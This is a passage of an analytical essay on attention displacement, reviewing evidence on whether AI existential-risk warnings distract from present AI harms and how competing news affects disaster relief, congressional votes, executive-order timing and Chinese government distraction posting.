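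Cooperation also occurs in news coverage. Zhu cites a study of news about AIDS, cancer and sexually transmitted diseases in which coverage of one disease either had no effect on coverage of the others or increased along with it. But closely related issues can also compete. A study of four months of Twitter posts, blogs and online news after the ferry *Sewol* sank in South Korea in 2014 found that attention to the ferry's owner displaced attention to the government. The two were rival candidates for blame in the same disaster. The recession, by contrast, probably gained attention from war news because reporters covering the war so often discussed the economy. Whether two issues compete may depend less on how similar they are than on whether a story about one can readily include the other.

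### Existential risk as a distraction

AI policy has its own long-running dispute about displacement. Some researchers and company leaders warn of existential risk, meaning here the risk that AI could lead to human extinction. Critics reply that these warnings draw attention away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions, invasions of privacy and misinformation. The dispute is a useful test of the first premise because both sides have made specific claims about which issue is losing attention to the other.

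The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell said in 2024 that concentrating on existential threats "only takes the focus away from things that are really important right now". *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes a 2023 *Nature* editorial that called for serious discussion of actual risks and said that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that Britain's House of Lords said exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues.

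These remarks are more persuasive as a claim about institutions than as a claim that ordinary people have stopped worrying about biased algorithms. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), written for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, makes the claim about institutions. It accepts that long-term risks matter and that work on present and future harms could in theory help each other, but it objects to a way of setting priorities in which "one framework is designed to override the other". If a funder multiplies even a 1% chance of extinction by all the people who might ever live, the result will exceed any benefit of stopping a discriminatory welfare system. A funder who applies this rule consistently will always put the present harm second, however serious it is.

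They support this with evidence of funding and political access. Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker, had directed $336 million to AI safety research. In 2022, a fellowship it funded placed a technology specialist with Senator Martin Heinrich, who became one of the four senators who led the Senate's work on AI policy over the next two years. These facts show that people worried about existential risk had influence, but not what that influence displaced. A funder that believes extinction is the main danger might otherwise have spent the $336 million on pandemics, and probably would not have spent it on audits of welfare software. The account also gives no evidence of what Heinrich's office would have worked on without the specialist.

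Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reject most of the causal links in the argument that talk of existential risk takes attention from present harms. As they reconstruct it, such talk does this by increasing hype and investment, letting technology executives dominate policy debates, allowing companies to direct discussion towards the future, and leading politicians to legislate for AI that does not yet exist. One of the researchers works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk.

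They suggest that the success of ChatGPT explains both the surge in investment and the growth in worry, so neither need have caused the other. They argue that executives were prominent in policy debates long before anyone discussed extinction by AI, and usually played risks down, as tobacco companies did. Their main example for legislation is California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills against deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. This is good evidence that existential risk had not taken over lawmaking. It is weaker evidence against displacement, because the legislature might have passed more or better deepfake bills if it had not also spent months on the bill that Newsom vetoed.

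Swoboda and colleagues allow for some distraction. A developer convinced that the main danger is a system with its own goals may see little point in removing racist text from the training data, which a developer worried about bias would do first. When one budget has to cover both concerns, spending more on one leaves less for the other.

The best direct evidence comes from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. One group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as an existential threat. A second group read about immediate harms, a third about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences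 in tone would not affect the answers.

Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits on how capable AI was of causing them, how likely they were within ten years, and how significant their impact would be. If existential risk distracts people from present harms, those who had read about extinction should have rated the immediate risks lower than the control group did.

On the whole, the existential headlines did not reduce concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, they raised the perceived capability of AI to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale, and its perceived capability to cause immediate harm by 0.18 points. The third and largest experiment confirmed the increase for existential harm on the five-point scale, but did not clearly confirm the increase for immediate harm. In every group of that experiment, people considered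 immediate harms more likely than existential ones, and expected the two to have about equal impact if they happened.

One result did point towards distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After a correction for the number of hypotheses, the *p*-value was 0.051, just above the conventional limit of 0.05. But in the third experiment, which had more participants and collected more ratings from each, the estimate was 0.11 points in the opposite direction and not statistically significant. An isolated result this close to significance is unsurprising, because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance across the three experiments.

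In one respect, the design makes distraction hard to detect, because the existential headlines didn't replace any other news. The treated group read five items and the control group read none, whereas an editor with room for five stories would have had to drop five others to run them. The questionnaire then asked everyone about bias, misinformation and job losses, which some people might not have thought of unprompted. The experiments show that learning about one AI danger doesn't make people dismiss another when someone asks about it. Hoes's own wording is more cautious than the paper's title. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, she said only that talk of distant dangers doesn't necessarily make people less alert to current ones.

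A survey about concern also cannot measure how an institution uses its space, money or time. Readers may remain worried about biased hiring software while a newspaper moves its only technology reporter to a story about superintelligence. Detecting that shift would require counting stories before and after it, using categories like those in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), which sorts the AI harms reported in the news into types and treats existential risk as one among several. A few trustees usually make funding decisions, and a public survey doesn't reveal their priorities. A legislator may share the public's concern about deepfakes but have only one afternoon free for AI. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* similarly concludes that the experiments weigh against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to regulators' attention, expertise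 and funding. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can leave well-documented harms in a "visibility gap".

Grunewald, whose 2023 analysis Swoboda and colleagues cite, looked for evidence of the institutional effect. Existential risk had received a burst of publicity that spring, when Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak about the dangers of AI and hundreds of researchers and executives signed a statement on extinction. Google searches for algorithmic bias and AI ethics rose, and prominent critics of existential-risk talk gained Twitter followers faster than before, although the critics' argument implies that interest in present harms should have fallen. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, about four times as much per year as its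 2021 grant. President Biden's executive order that autumn covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as catastrophic risks.

Interest in a subject can grow after the publicity and still be lower than it would have been without it. If monthly searches for algorithmic bias rose from 100 to 150 but would otherwise have reached 180, the publicity displaced 30 searches. ChatGPT had increased interest in everything to do with AI, and Grunewald tried to allow for this with a statistical model in which general interest in AI affects both subjects. Most of the estimated effects were indistinguishable from zero. Searches for copyright fell slightly as interest in existential risk rose, while searches for the Algorithmic Justice League increased by a similar amount. The model assumes that no other hidden influence affected both sets of searches. Grunewald, whose own work in AI governance is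 closer to the existential-risk side, accepts that this assumption is unlikely to hold and calls the evidence weak. Follower and search counts are also poor measures of how regulators spend their time, and many grants take so long to arrange that a change in interest might not show up in funding for a year or more.

The evidence suggests that headlines about existential risk do not make people care less about AI's present harms, and support for groups working on those harms did not visibly collapse in 2023. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who had himself argued that existential risk was a distraction, has since said he was wrong about both individual opinion and policy. In policy, he thinks people working on existential risk and people working on present harms have often benefited from each other's efforts. Whether attention to existential risk diverts budgets and officials' time is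 still an open question, because nobody has measured what institutions would have done otherwise.

### Fixed and elastic attention

Attention is fixed when a channel has a set number of places and nobody can add more before the decision. Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 held four roundtables on risks. Three dealt with subjects connected to existential risk, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness. Within that programme, a second session on fairness would have replaced one of the others. The organisers said that existing international processes and national governments were better placed to handle present harms. The summit's choice displaced little attention overall if those bodies were handling such harms, but a good deal if they were waiting for the summit to take the lead.

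Given time, most institutions can cover more issues. A newspaper that cannot fit another story on tomorrow's front page can hire a second technology reporter next year, and a parliament can set up a new committee. Extra capacity for AI has to come from somewhere, but it may come from a subject that neither side of the argument was watching. A committee formed because members were frightened by talk of extinction might also hold hearings on biased hiring software, and take its staff from transport policy. Both AI issues would gain attention, and comparing them would not reveal the loss to transport policy. Hoes and Gilardi asked participants about the importance of other societal issues, but the distraction test in their article covers only the harms of AI.

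A person's total concern appears to be able to expand more than Zhu's model allows, at least when a survey lets people rate several dangers separately. Reading time is harder to expand. Someone can worry about lead, the stadium and extinction all at once, but she can read about only one of them at a time. The town clerk's limit is stricter still, because if the council votes before he reaches the nurse's letter, his undiminished concern about lead makes no difference.

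## What happens to decisions when other news takes the space

In May 1999 a storm in India killed 278 people and affected about 40,000. On the same day, a 15-year-old shot and wounded six classmates at a high school near Atlanta. This was a month after the Columbine school massacre, so American television networks covered the shooting extensively. They did not cover the storm. About a year earlier, when there was less breaking news, a storm of almost the same size in India had made the evening news. Two days later the US ambassador declared it a disaster, which released American relief. He made no declaration in 1999, and the victims got nothing from the US government.

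The argument's second premise is that a loss of attention changes important decisions. The two storms fit this premise well, but they may have differed in ways that a death toll doesn't show. *News Droughts, News Floods, and U. S. Disaster Relief* (Eisensee and Strömberg, 2007) opens with the two storms and tests the premise on about 5,000 disasters.

### Disasters that competed with the Olympic Games

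Eisensee and Strömberg collected data on 5,212 natural disasters in 143 countries between 1968 and 2002. For each one, they recorded whether a major American network's evening news covered it and whether the US Office of Foreign Disaster Assistance gave relief. The networks covered about 10% of the disasters, and the office responded to 19%. The office could act only after an ambassador or another senior official had declared a disaster. For most of the period, that declaration let the embassy spend up to $25,000 immediately, and officials then decided whether to send more.

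Simply comparing aid for disasters that did and didn't make the news would give a misleading estimate of how coverage affects aid. An earthquake that kills thousands attracts both coverage and aid, and would do so even if no official watched the news. Officials who have already decided to help may also alert reporters, in which case the decision to help causes the coverage.

Eisensee and Strömberg dealt with this by using instrumental variables, which change the suspected cause (here, news coverage) and affect the outcome only through that cause. They serve the same purpose as the coin that King and colleagues flipped to decide when newspapers would publish their articles. The Olympic Games are a good candidate because they fill newscasts but don't affect where floods happen or how many people they kill. If disasters during the Games get less coverage and less relief, severity can't explain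 the difference in relief, and the lost coverage probably does.

Only 448 of the disasters happened close enough to an Olympics to be useful, so the researchers added a second instrument, news pressure, which measures how much other newsworthy material competes for space. They calculated it from the minutes each newscast spent on its first three stories, taking the median across the networks each day and averaging it over the 40 days after a disaster. The average was 7.7 minutes. On the day in October 1995 when a jury acquitted O. J. Simpson of murder, the top three stories took 16.5 minutes, and NBC covered nothing else.

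When the top three stories ran 2.4 minutes longer, a disaster's chance of coverage fell by 4 percentage points and its chance of relief fell by 3. A disaster during the Olympics was about 5 percentage points less likely to make the news and 6 points less likely to receive relief. These comparisons control for country, year, month and type of disaster. The month matters because storms and the amount of news both vary by season, and news is scarce in early summer. Neither the length of the top stories nor the Olympics was related to the number of people a disaster killed or affected, as one would expect if the timing was due to chance.

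The effect looks larger when expressed in deaths. A tenfold increase in deaths raised the chance of relief by about 10 percentage points, while moving from the quietest news period in the data to the busiest lowered it by about 8. A disaster in the busiest period therefore needed nearly six times as many deaths to have the same chance of relief as one in the quietest. A disaster during the Olympics needed about three times as many as one on an ordinary day.

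### Borderline disasters

The two results for news pressure also give a rough estimate of what coverage itself does:

effect of coverage on relief ≈ change in relief / change in coverage = 3 / 4 = 75 percentage points

If busy news leads to four fewer news stories and three fewer relief decisions per 100 disasters, each lost story accounts for about three quarters of a lost relief decision. Using both instruments and adjusting for severity, Eisensee and Strömberg estimated that coverage raised the chance of relief by 68 percentage points. The direction of the effect is fairly secure, but its size is uncertain. The standard error was 25 points, so the conventional margin of error runs from about 18 points to about 118, although a probability can't change by more than 100.

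They also concluded that coverage raises the chance of relief by no more than about 16 percentage points on average. That figure comes from comparing covered and uncovered disasters that killed and affected similar numbers of people. It is probably an upper limit, because the covered disasters were likely worse in ways the records don't show.

The two figures differ because they describe different disasters. The average is lowered by disasters for which coverage makes no difference to relief, such as the Indian Ocean tsunami of 2004, which was certain to receive it, and many small landslides, which had no chance of it. The instruments can't measure the effect of coverage on these disasters, because a tsunami makes the news even during the Olympics and a small landslide is left out even in a quiet week. The estimate of 68 points applies only to disasters that the networks would cover in a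 quiet week and drop in a busy one.

Suppose that 15 of every 100 disasters would get relief if they made the news but not otherwise. On average, coverage then raises the chance of relief by 15 percentage points. Suppose also that ten of the 100 are borderline for the networks, and that seven of those ten are among the 15. Among the borderline disasters, coverage raises the chance of relief by 70 points. This overlap between the two groups is plausible because death tolls and other visible features influence editors and officials in much the same way.

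Attention displacement affects only borderline stories, because the others would run, or not run, regardless of competing news. The larger figure is therefore the better guide to what a disaster loses when its story is displaced, and the smaller figure is a poor reason to dismiss the problem. But the larger figure doesn't apply to every story that a much greater volume of content might displace. As competition grows, it also displaces stories about more serious disasters, which officials may hear about without television.

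The 68-point estimate also assumes that competing events reduce relief only by reducing coverage of the disaster. The data can't prove this, and it would be false if those events also distracted officials directly. For example, an ambassador who spent the week following the Simpson trial might have neglected a flood even if every network had reported it.

Eisensee and Strömberg checked in several ways whether big events affected relief by distracting officials directly. They removed the Summer Games of 1968, 1972, 1980 and 1984, which had created political issues of their own, and the link between the Olympics and relief was just as strong. The estimated effect of baseball's World Series, which involves even less diplomatic work, was similar but too imprecise to be statistically significant. They also dropped the third of disasters with the highest news pressure in each year, reasoning that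 officials are unlikely to declare a disaster just because there is little other news. The estimated effect of coverage remained about as large, but the smaller sample made it much less certain. Finally, the Olympics and news pressure gave compatible estimates when used separately. This is only partly reassuring, because both estimates would be wrong in the same direction if big events distracted officials as well as editors.

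If other news distracted officials directly, rather than only by reducing television coverage of a disaster, an estimate of television's influence on their decisions would be seriously flawed. This would be less of a problem for the premise that one subject can displace another in people's attention, because an official who overlooks a flood while absorbed in a trial is also an example of displacement, with the same result for the victims.

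The study provides strong evidence that news coverage affects decisions about American relief, but it does not establish how. Viewers may press their representatives to act, politicians may want credit for a response that people will see, or officials may take a news story as a sign that the public cares. The researchers also did not estimate how many people died for lack of American help, which would depend on what other donors did.

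### Choosing a busy day

The ambassador in India probably didn't know that a school shooting would keep the storm off the news, but other officials can check a calendar for scheduled news events. In *Attack When the World Is Not Watching?*, a working paper published in a journal in 2018, Durante and Zhuravskaya (2015) examined whether Israeli forces and Palestinian militants timed their attacks to coincide with other American news. They used daily records from September 2000 to November 2011, when the conflict killed 6,401 Palestinians and 1,289 Israelis. They measured news pressure on the three main American networks, excluding all stories about Israel or Palestine so that the fighting itself would not distort the measure.

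*Independent Media and Contemporary Military Doctrines* (Zhuravskaya, 2017) reports that Israel carried out an attack on 53.2% of days just before a major American political or sports event, such as an election or a World Cup match, and on 38.7% of other days. Durante and Zhuravskaya put the difference at 11 percentage points after allowing for the season, the day of the week and recent Palestinian attacks. When scheduled events added four minutes to the next day's top three stories, the probability of a deadly Israeli attack rose by 24.5 points. Four extra minutes of news of all kinds, including unexpected events, were associated with a rise of only 3 points, which makes sense if planners can time attacks only around events they foresee. Palestinian attacks showed no such pattern.

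The main rival explanation is that a common cause, such as a development in the Iraq war, filled American newscasts and changed Israeli strategy at the same time. The researchers therefore relied on events with fixed dates and no connection to the Middle East. They excluded party conventions and State of the Union addresses because the speakers often discussed foreign policy. They also tested natural disasters in the United States, which raise news pressure without warning, and found no link with Israeli attacks.

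The type of attack also fits deliberate timing. Attacks with heavy weapons, which carry more risk to civilians, followed the American news, while operations to kill a particular militant leader, which commanders can't easily postpone, did not. The link was with news on the day after an attack, when American reports were more likely to include funerals and interviews with relatives. But an American election also keeps politicians in Washington busy, so Israeli planners may have hoped to avoid official criticism as well as television pictures. The link with next-day news makes the media explanation more likely but doesn't rule out a wish to avoid official criticism.

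The timing may also have changed the total number of attacks, but the researchers didn't have enough data to tell by how much. If commanders only moved attacks to busier news days, the model predicts 12 a month whatever is on American television, so other news changed what Americans saw but not how many attacks took place. If commanders cancelled attacks that would have attracted attention, it predicts from seven in a month of very quiet news to 18 in a month of very busy news.

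Djourelova and Durante (2019), in *Media Attention and Strategic Timing in Politics*, applied a similar method to executive orders, directives with the force of law that American presidents can sign on any day without a vote in Congress. They compared the dates of 1,647 orders from 1979 to 2016 with the next day's news pressure. When the top three stories ran five minutes longer, the chance that the president had signed at least one order the day before was 2.3 percentage points higher, a 23% increase on the usual 10%. This held only when the opposing party controlled at least one chamber of Congress.

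The pattern did not appear under a friendly Congress, as it presumably would have if presidents were just clearing their desks before big events. It came from orders on subjects that the president and Congress had recently disagreed about. There was no sign of it among routine orders on government operations, or just before earthquakes, terrorist attacks and mass shootings.

Djourelova and Durante couldn't rule out that presidents create some of the competing news themselves. About 15% of the predictable news mentioned the president, and executive orders coincided both with that news and with news that didn't mention him. In some cases, presidents could therefore have created a diversion rather than timed an order to coincide with other news.

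Another reason to be cautious about the result is that most executive orders had little coverage to lose. Busy news cut the time that newscasts gave to orders by about 75%, but only about 1.4% of orders made the evening news on the day of signing or the next day. Presidents may still have worried about the few that could cause trouble, and coverage of orders did coincide with slightly higher disapproval when Congress was hostile. The study suggests that presidents care about the news when they choose a date, but it doesn't show that a quiet week would have stopped them from signing.

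### Votes while viewers watch a storm

Members of Congress can choose how they vote, but usually not when. Kaplan, Spenkuch and Yuan (2018), in *Natural Disasters, Moral Hazard, and Special Interests in Congress*, examined how they vote just after a disaster. They matched 200 natural disasters in the United States with votes in the House of Representatives on 1,525 bills. For each bill, they knew which interest groups had supported or opposed it and how much those groups had given to each representative. For example, one congressman who voted for a bill to weaken consumer protections in car loans had received $254,050 from its supporters and $1,000 from its opponents.

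On the day a disaster struck, political coverage fell by about 0.6 minutes in a standard half-hour newscast, and it took about three days to recover. Representatives also became more likely to side with their donors. The measured link between money and votes more than doubled, from its normal level of about 0.020 to about 0.055 on the day of the disaster and 0.045 the day after. Representatives from states the disaster had not touched shifted in the same way.

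This doesn't show that donations buy votes, because interest groups tend to give money to politicians who already agree with them. Representatives voted with their main donors about 81% of the time overall. Those who have less fear of criticism may be following their own convictions, which their donors share, but in either case their decisions change when voters are paying attention to other news.

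Kaplan and colleagues worried most that Congress might add disaster relief to a bill just before the vote. The relief would make the bill more popular, and because most interest-group money supports bills, the extra votes would look like a victory for donors. But representatives whose donors opposed a bill became more likely to vote against it, which extra relief money would not explain. The result also held when the researchers removed every bill whose description suggested an emergency. They found no rush of votes after disasters, and no sign that party leaders used the opportunity to bring forward bills that interested more lobby groups.

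Thirty-six seconds of lost television coverage seems a small cause for such a large change, especially as every vote stays on the public record. Kaplan and colleagues treat the newscasts as a proxy for a wider drop in attention that includes local papers and everyday conversation. This is reasonable, but it means they measured only part of the proposed cause.

Balles, Matter and Stutzer (2024), in *Special Interest Groups Versus Voters and the Political Economics of Attention*, reached a similar conclusion from 666 House votes between 2005 and 2018. Representatives were more likely to vote against their constituents' preferred position if they had received more money from groups on the other side, and the effect was larger when disasters and similar events had drawn attention away from politics. Votes against constituents are a closer measure of harm to voters than votes that agree with donors,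 since donors and voters sometimes want the same thing. Balles and colleagues attribute most of the effect to opportunism by individual representatives rather than to the scheduling of controversial votes. But the two teams used nearly the same data sources, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent studies would be.

Unexpected disasters changed votes in Congress but had no effect on Israeli attacks or executive orders, probably because attacks and orders take more preparation. Military planners and White House lawyers can't produce an operation or an order within hours of an earthquake, but a representative whose vote is already scheduled for that day only has to change sides.

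### Disasters with little coverage to lose

All these studies concern American television, mostly during a period when it dominated the news. More recently, Fetzer and Garg (2025), in *Social and Genetic Ties Drive Skewed Cross-Border Media Coverage of Disasters*, studied how foreign media responded to 3,769 disasters, using 135 million articles published since 2016 by 466 news sources in 123 countries. Coverage of the affected country rose by 7.4% in the three days after an earthquake, compared with 2.9% after industrial and transport accidents, 2.1% after wildfires and 1.3% after storms. They found no reliable increase after floods, droughts or extreme temperatures.

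Coverage also rose with the number of deaths, especially above about 20, and deaths had a larger effect when the two countries had close social ties. Fetzer and Garg used their model to estimate that a storm that killed 100 people in Bangladesh would get about the same increase in German media coverage as one that killed 62 in Mexico or 43 in Italy. These comparisons are rough, because the model explained only about 19% of the variation in coverage, even with the type of disaster, its death toll, its length and the ties between the countries included.

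This is evidence of skewed coverage, not of displacement. Fetzer and Garg did not test whether floods would get more attention in a week without an earthquake. If foreign editors ignore a drought even when nothing else is happening, competing news can't reduce its coverage much.

Eisensee and Strömberg found a similar order of preference on American television. The networks covered about 30% of earthquakes and volcanic eruptions but less than 5% of droughts, food shortages and epidemics. A food shortage had to kill about 39,000 times as many people as an eruption to have the same chance of coverage. A quieter news week would do little to prevent neglect of famines, because the larger problem is how editors choose stories in any week.

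### From newscasts to AI

These studies are good evidence that lost attention can cause harm. The disaster study is the most persuasive because the relief decision changed even though the victims and the Olympic organisers had no influence over each other. The timing studies suggest that officials may also act on a loss of attention before it happens. Whether the people who lose out have also been wronged is a separate question.

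The findings don't transfer easily to AI, though, because everything that displaced a disaster or an executive order in these studies was newsworthy. Editors chose the Simpson verdict because they expected viewers to switch channels if the news didn't cover it. Ten thousand machine-written posts about nothing in particular would not have displaced any of the evening news. AI-generated content could have the effect of an Olympics only if it interested editors and audiences, or if it entered a channel where nobody selects for interest, as the stadium letters did when the clerk read them in order of arrival.

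News also came through few outlets, each with limited room for stories. In January 2002, 82% of Americans named television as their main source of national and international news, and the three largest networks each had half an hour in the evening. Stories dropped from those broadcasts lost much of their audience. Now, if a story drops out of one social media feed, an official can still learn of it from a colleague, another platform or an aid agency's alert.

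The 68-point estimate therefore can't be used to predict what an AI system would do. The closest modern equivalent to the disaster study's setting would be an office that relies on a single inbox or daily summary and has to decide before anyone can point out an item it missed. A town council with one clerk fits that description better than a national electorate does.

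## Diversion and flooding as deliberate tactics

A president who signs an order on a busy news day takes advantage of competition for attention that other people created. The argument's third premise begins with the stronger claim that people also create this competition themselves to draw attention away from something. The best-documented cases are older than AI systems that can write convincing posts, so we can judge the tactic separately from the technology.

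In August 2014 an earthquake killed and injured thousands of people in the Chinese province of Yunnan. Within hours, an internet celebrity's apparent confession to gambling and prostitution filled the Chinese media, and the Chinese Red Cross begged the public to ignore it. Lewandowsky, Jetter and Ecker (2020), in *Using the president’s tweets to understand political diversion*, retell the case from Margaret Roberts's book *Censored*. On this account, the government promoted the scandal to distract people from the earthquake and its poor preparations for it. Unlike a ban on an article, which interferes with the writer, flooding the news with a scandal interferes with readers by making news of the earthquake harder to find. This is one reason Roberts counts flooding as censorship.

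But celebrity scandals also fill newspapers in countries where no official promotes them. To call this a successful diversion, an investigator would need evidence that officials promoted the confession because of the earthquake, and that the earthquake then received less attention than it otherwise would have. The Red Cross appeal suggests that people close to the relief effort thought they were losing the public's attention, but it doesn't show what officials intended.

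### The Zhanggong emails

Evidence of intent usually has to come from inside the organisation responsible. In December 2014, an anonymous blogger released two years of emails to and from the Internet Propaganda Office of Zhanggong, a district of about 468,000 people in Jiangxi province. *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction* (King, Pan and Roberts, 2017) used these emails to study the "50-cent party", people whom the government directs to post comments as if they were ordinary citizens. Its members were rumoured to earn 50 Chinese cents (about $0.08) per comment. Journalists and most scholars, including the three researchers, had believed that these commenters spent their time arguing with the government's critics.

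Employees had emailed copies of their posts to the propaganda office to claim credit for them. The researchers found 43,757 such posts in 1,208 of 2,341 emails. More than 200 government agencies, including the district's commerce and tax bureaus, produced over 99% of the posts. The researchers found no evidence in the emails that anyone was paid 50 cents per post.

The researchers then sorted posts into five categories, leaving out irrelevant ones such as advertisements. "Argumentative praise or criticism" covers posts that take a side on a controversial issue. "Cheerleading" covers patriotism, inspirational slogans and gratitude to historical heroes. Two people independently coded the same 200 test posts and agreed on 93% of them. The table compares posts by people whom other users had accused of belonging to the 50-cent party with the leaked posts and with posts from suspected members across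 China.

| Category | Accused users | Leaked posts | Suspected members in 100 counties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taunting foreign countries | 29% | almost none | 4% |
| Argumentative praise or criticism | 36% | almost none | 4% |
| Non-argumentative praise or suggestions | 22% | 14% | 9% |
| Factual reporting | 8% | few | 18% |
| Cheerleading | 5% | about 80% | 64% |

None of the leaked posts in a random sample of 200 taunted a foreign country or argued with anyone. Employees might have reported only their most cheerful work, so the researchers also collected 167,977 posts from 498 Weibo accounts named in the emails (Weibo is a Chinese platform similar to Twitter). Only 6% of those posts were argumentative.

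Zhanggong could be unusual because of its long revolutionary history, so the researchers also studied other counties, where they had no leaked emails to identify 50-cent accounts. They looked instead for accounts that had commented on or forwarded a post by the county government and had ten followers or fewer. Of the 498 known accounts, 202 met both criteria, and their posts were much like those of the other 296. The last column of the table covers accounts that met both criteria in a random sample of counties.

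An ordinary supporter of the county government could also fit the description. King and colleagues therefore sent private messages to a sample of the suspected accounts, praising a comment and asking whether the owner had experience of "public opinion guidance", the official term for this work. Of those who replied, 59% said yes, compared with 57% of known members and 19% of users who were probably not members. This supports the method, but only 6.5% of people replied. The researchers also withheld the sample sizes, so outsiders can't judge how precise the comparison is.

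### From one district to 448 million posts

The famous estimate of 448 million posts a year starts from the 30,215 leaked posts that employees wrote in one 12-month period. Zhanggong had 1,031 accounts with both signs, but only 202 of them appeared in the emails, so the researchers multiplied the posts by 1,031/202. They then worked out the number of posts per internet user and applied it first to Jiangxi and then to all of China:

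30,215 × 1,031 / 202 ≈ 154,216 posts in Zhanggong

154,216 / (468,461 × 0.62) ≈ 0.531 posts per internet user

0.531 × 20.05 million users ≈ 10.65 million posts in Jiangxi

(10.65 million / 14.68 million users) × 617.58 million users ≈ 448 million posts in China

The calculation uses two figures for the number of internet users in Jiangxi. The 20.05 million comes from applying national rates of internet use to the province's urban and rural populations, and the 14.68 million is a count of actual users. Applying the Zhanggong rate of 0.531 directly to the whole country would give about 328 million posts. The higher total of 448 million is reasonable if people in Zhanggong, like others in Jiangxi, were online less than the national rates imply. King and colleagues published every assumption so that others could change it, but they gave no margin of error. Both totals also depend on one district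 being typical of the country, so "hundreds of millions" is a safer summary than 448 million.

Even the higher total is small compared with everything else people posted. About 212 million of the posts went to commercial sites, which carried some 80 billion posts a year, so roughly one post in 380 came from the 50-cent party. (The paper's figure of one in 178 comes from dividing all 448 million posts by the 80 billion, although more than half of those 448 million appeared on government sites.) If the posts were spread evenly, someone who read 100 posts a day would see one about every four days, and it would displace almost nothing. To have a large effect, the posts would have to be concentrated in particular places or at particular times.

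### Bursts of posts and their purpose

The Zhanggong employees concentrated their posts in bursts. After deadly riots in Shanshan, Xinjiang, in the summer of 2013, the district sent an email at 5:30 p.m. that called the event terrorism and highlighted three popular posts about Xinjiang. By 8 p.m. it had reported to the city that it had created hundreds of posts on subjects such as local economic development and the president's "China Dream" slogan. Another burst came in early May 2014, just after a railway explosion in Urumqi, with 3,500 posts about good government and other subjects.

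King and colleagues observed the content and timing of these posts and, as they acknowledge, inferred that the purpose was to distract people from protests and other collective action. The Shanshan case supports this inference well, but the two bursts that followed violence contained only about 4,600 posts, roughly a tenth of the archive. The largest burst, of more than 18,000 posts, praised veterans and martyrs at the Qingming festival, when Chinese families honour their dead. King and colleagues point out that Qingming has a history of protest and that the authorities had told local governments to be vigilant. Still, a propaganda office might well praise dead heroes at Qingming even if nobody had ever protested then. The theory is also hard to refute because it predicts bursts after riots, on holidays and around political meetings, which together cover much of the calendar.

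King and colleagues consider several other explanations. Propaganda workers may write slogans out of habit, because slogans are easy and nobody rewards them for doing better. The researchers accept that this is possible but think it fits the timing poorly. The posts might also be meant to create a general good mood that extends to the government. The researchers expect this effect to be small and think an experiment could test it. Or the government might want to dilute criticism, but they doubt this because posts about martyrs don't change the balance of praise and criticism on any particular issue. Slogans push a critic's post down the page whether the office wanted to distract readers or dilute criticism, so the difference matters little for attention displacement.

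The leaked instructions are the most direct evidence of purpose. They told employees to promote unity "through positive publicity" and to "actively guide public opinion during emergency events", a term that includes protests. "Guide" could mean either distract or persuade. When a draft of the study reached the press, *Global Times*, a newspaper under the Communist Party's main daily, published an editorial that defended public opinion guidance and disputed none of the main findings. King and colleagues treat this as tacit confirmation from the government. The lack of dispute is weak evidence, but the editorial also acknowledged that the system exists partly to stop contentious issues from spreading online, which is much closer to an admission of purpose.

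Distraction would also make sense as a strategy, because answering a critic keeps the critic's subject alive. Complaints on social media help the central government judge local officials, so it has a reason to leave them up. In King and colleagues' theory, the government mostly tolerates complaints and uses censorship and distraction against posts that might lead to street protests.

King and colleagues documented an enormous effort to change what people see, but they did not establish that the distraction worked. They expected large bursts of irrelevant posts to distract some readers, but had no measure of what people read or overlooked and said they could not quantify the effect.

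### Tweets and the next day's news

An American president has no comparable staff of pseudonymous commenters, so he can change the subject only if journalists or the public follow him. In late 2016 Donald Trump repeatedly tweeted attacks on the cast of a Broadway play, just as news emerged that he had agreed to pay $25 million to settle lawsuits over Trump University. Americans searched Google far more for the play than for the settlement, but that doesn't show how many would have looked up the settlement if Trump had not tweeted about the play.

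Lewandowsky and colleagues tried to measure both the attempt and its result. They studied Trump's first two years in office, when special counsel Robert Mueller was investigating Russian interference in the 2016 election and possible links to Trump's campaign. For each of 731 days, they counted *New York Times* articles and ABC evening news headlines that mentioned Russia or Mueller. They also counted how often Trump's tweets used the words "China", "jobs" and "immigration", which they chose to represent his favourite subjects. Two linked regressions then tested the two steps of a diversion:

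tweets today = β × Mueller coverage today + controls

Mueller coverage today = γ × tweets yesterday + controls

If Trump responds to bad news by changing the subject, β should be positive. If journalists follow him to the new subject, γ should be negative. The controls included a separate baseline for each week, long-term trends, and earlier values of the outcome variable.

Both coefficients had the expected signs. Each additional ABC headline about the investigation was associated with 0.213 more uses of the three words that day (*p* = 0.012), and each additional *Times* article with 0.012 more (*p* = 0.005). Each additional use was associated with 0.403 fewer *Times* articles and 0.038 fewer ABC headlines about the investigation the next day. The *p*-value for this decrease was 0.052 for each outlet, just above the conventional limit, and correcting for similarity between neighbouring days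 raised it to between 0.06 and 0.07. When the researchers averaged the two outlets, it fell to 0.016.

Even if both links are causal, the estimated diversion is small. One extra ABC headline leads to 0.213 more uses of the words, which remove 0.213 × 0.038 ≈ 0.008 headlines the next day, or less than 1% of the extra coverage. To remove one headline, Trump would have had to use the words about 26 more times in a day, and he averaged seven tweets a day. He may also have diverted attention in ways that counting these three words would miss, such as picking fights.

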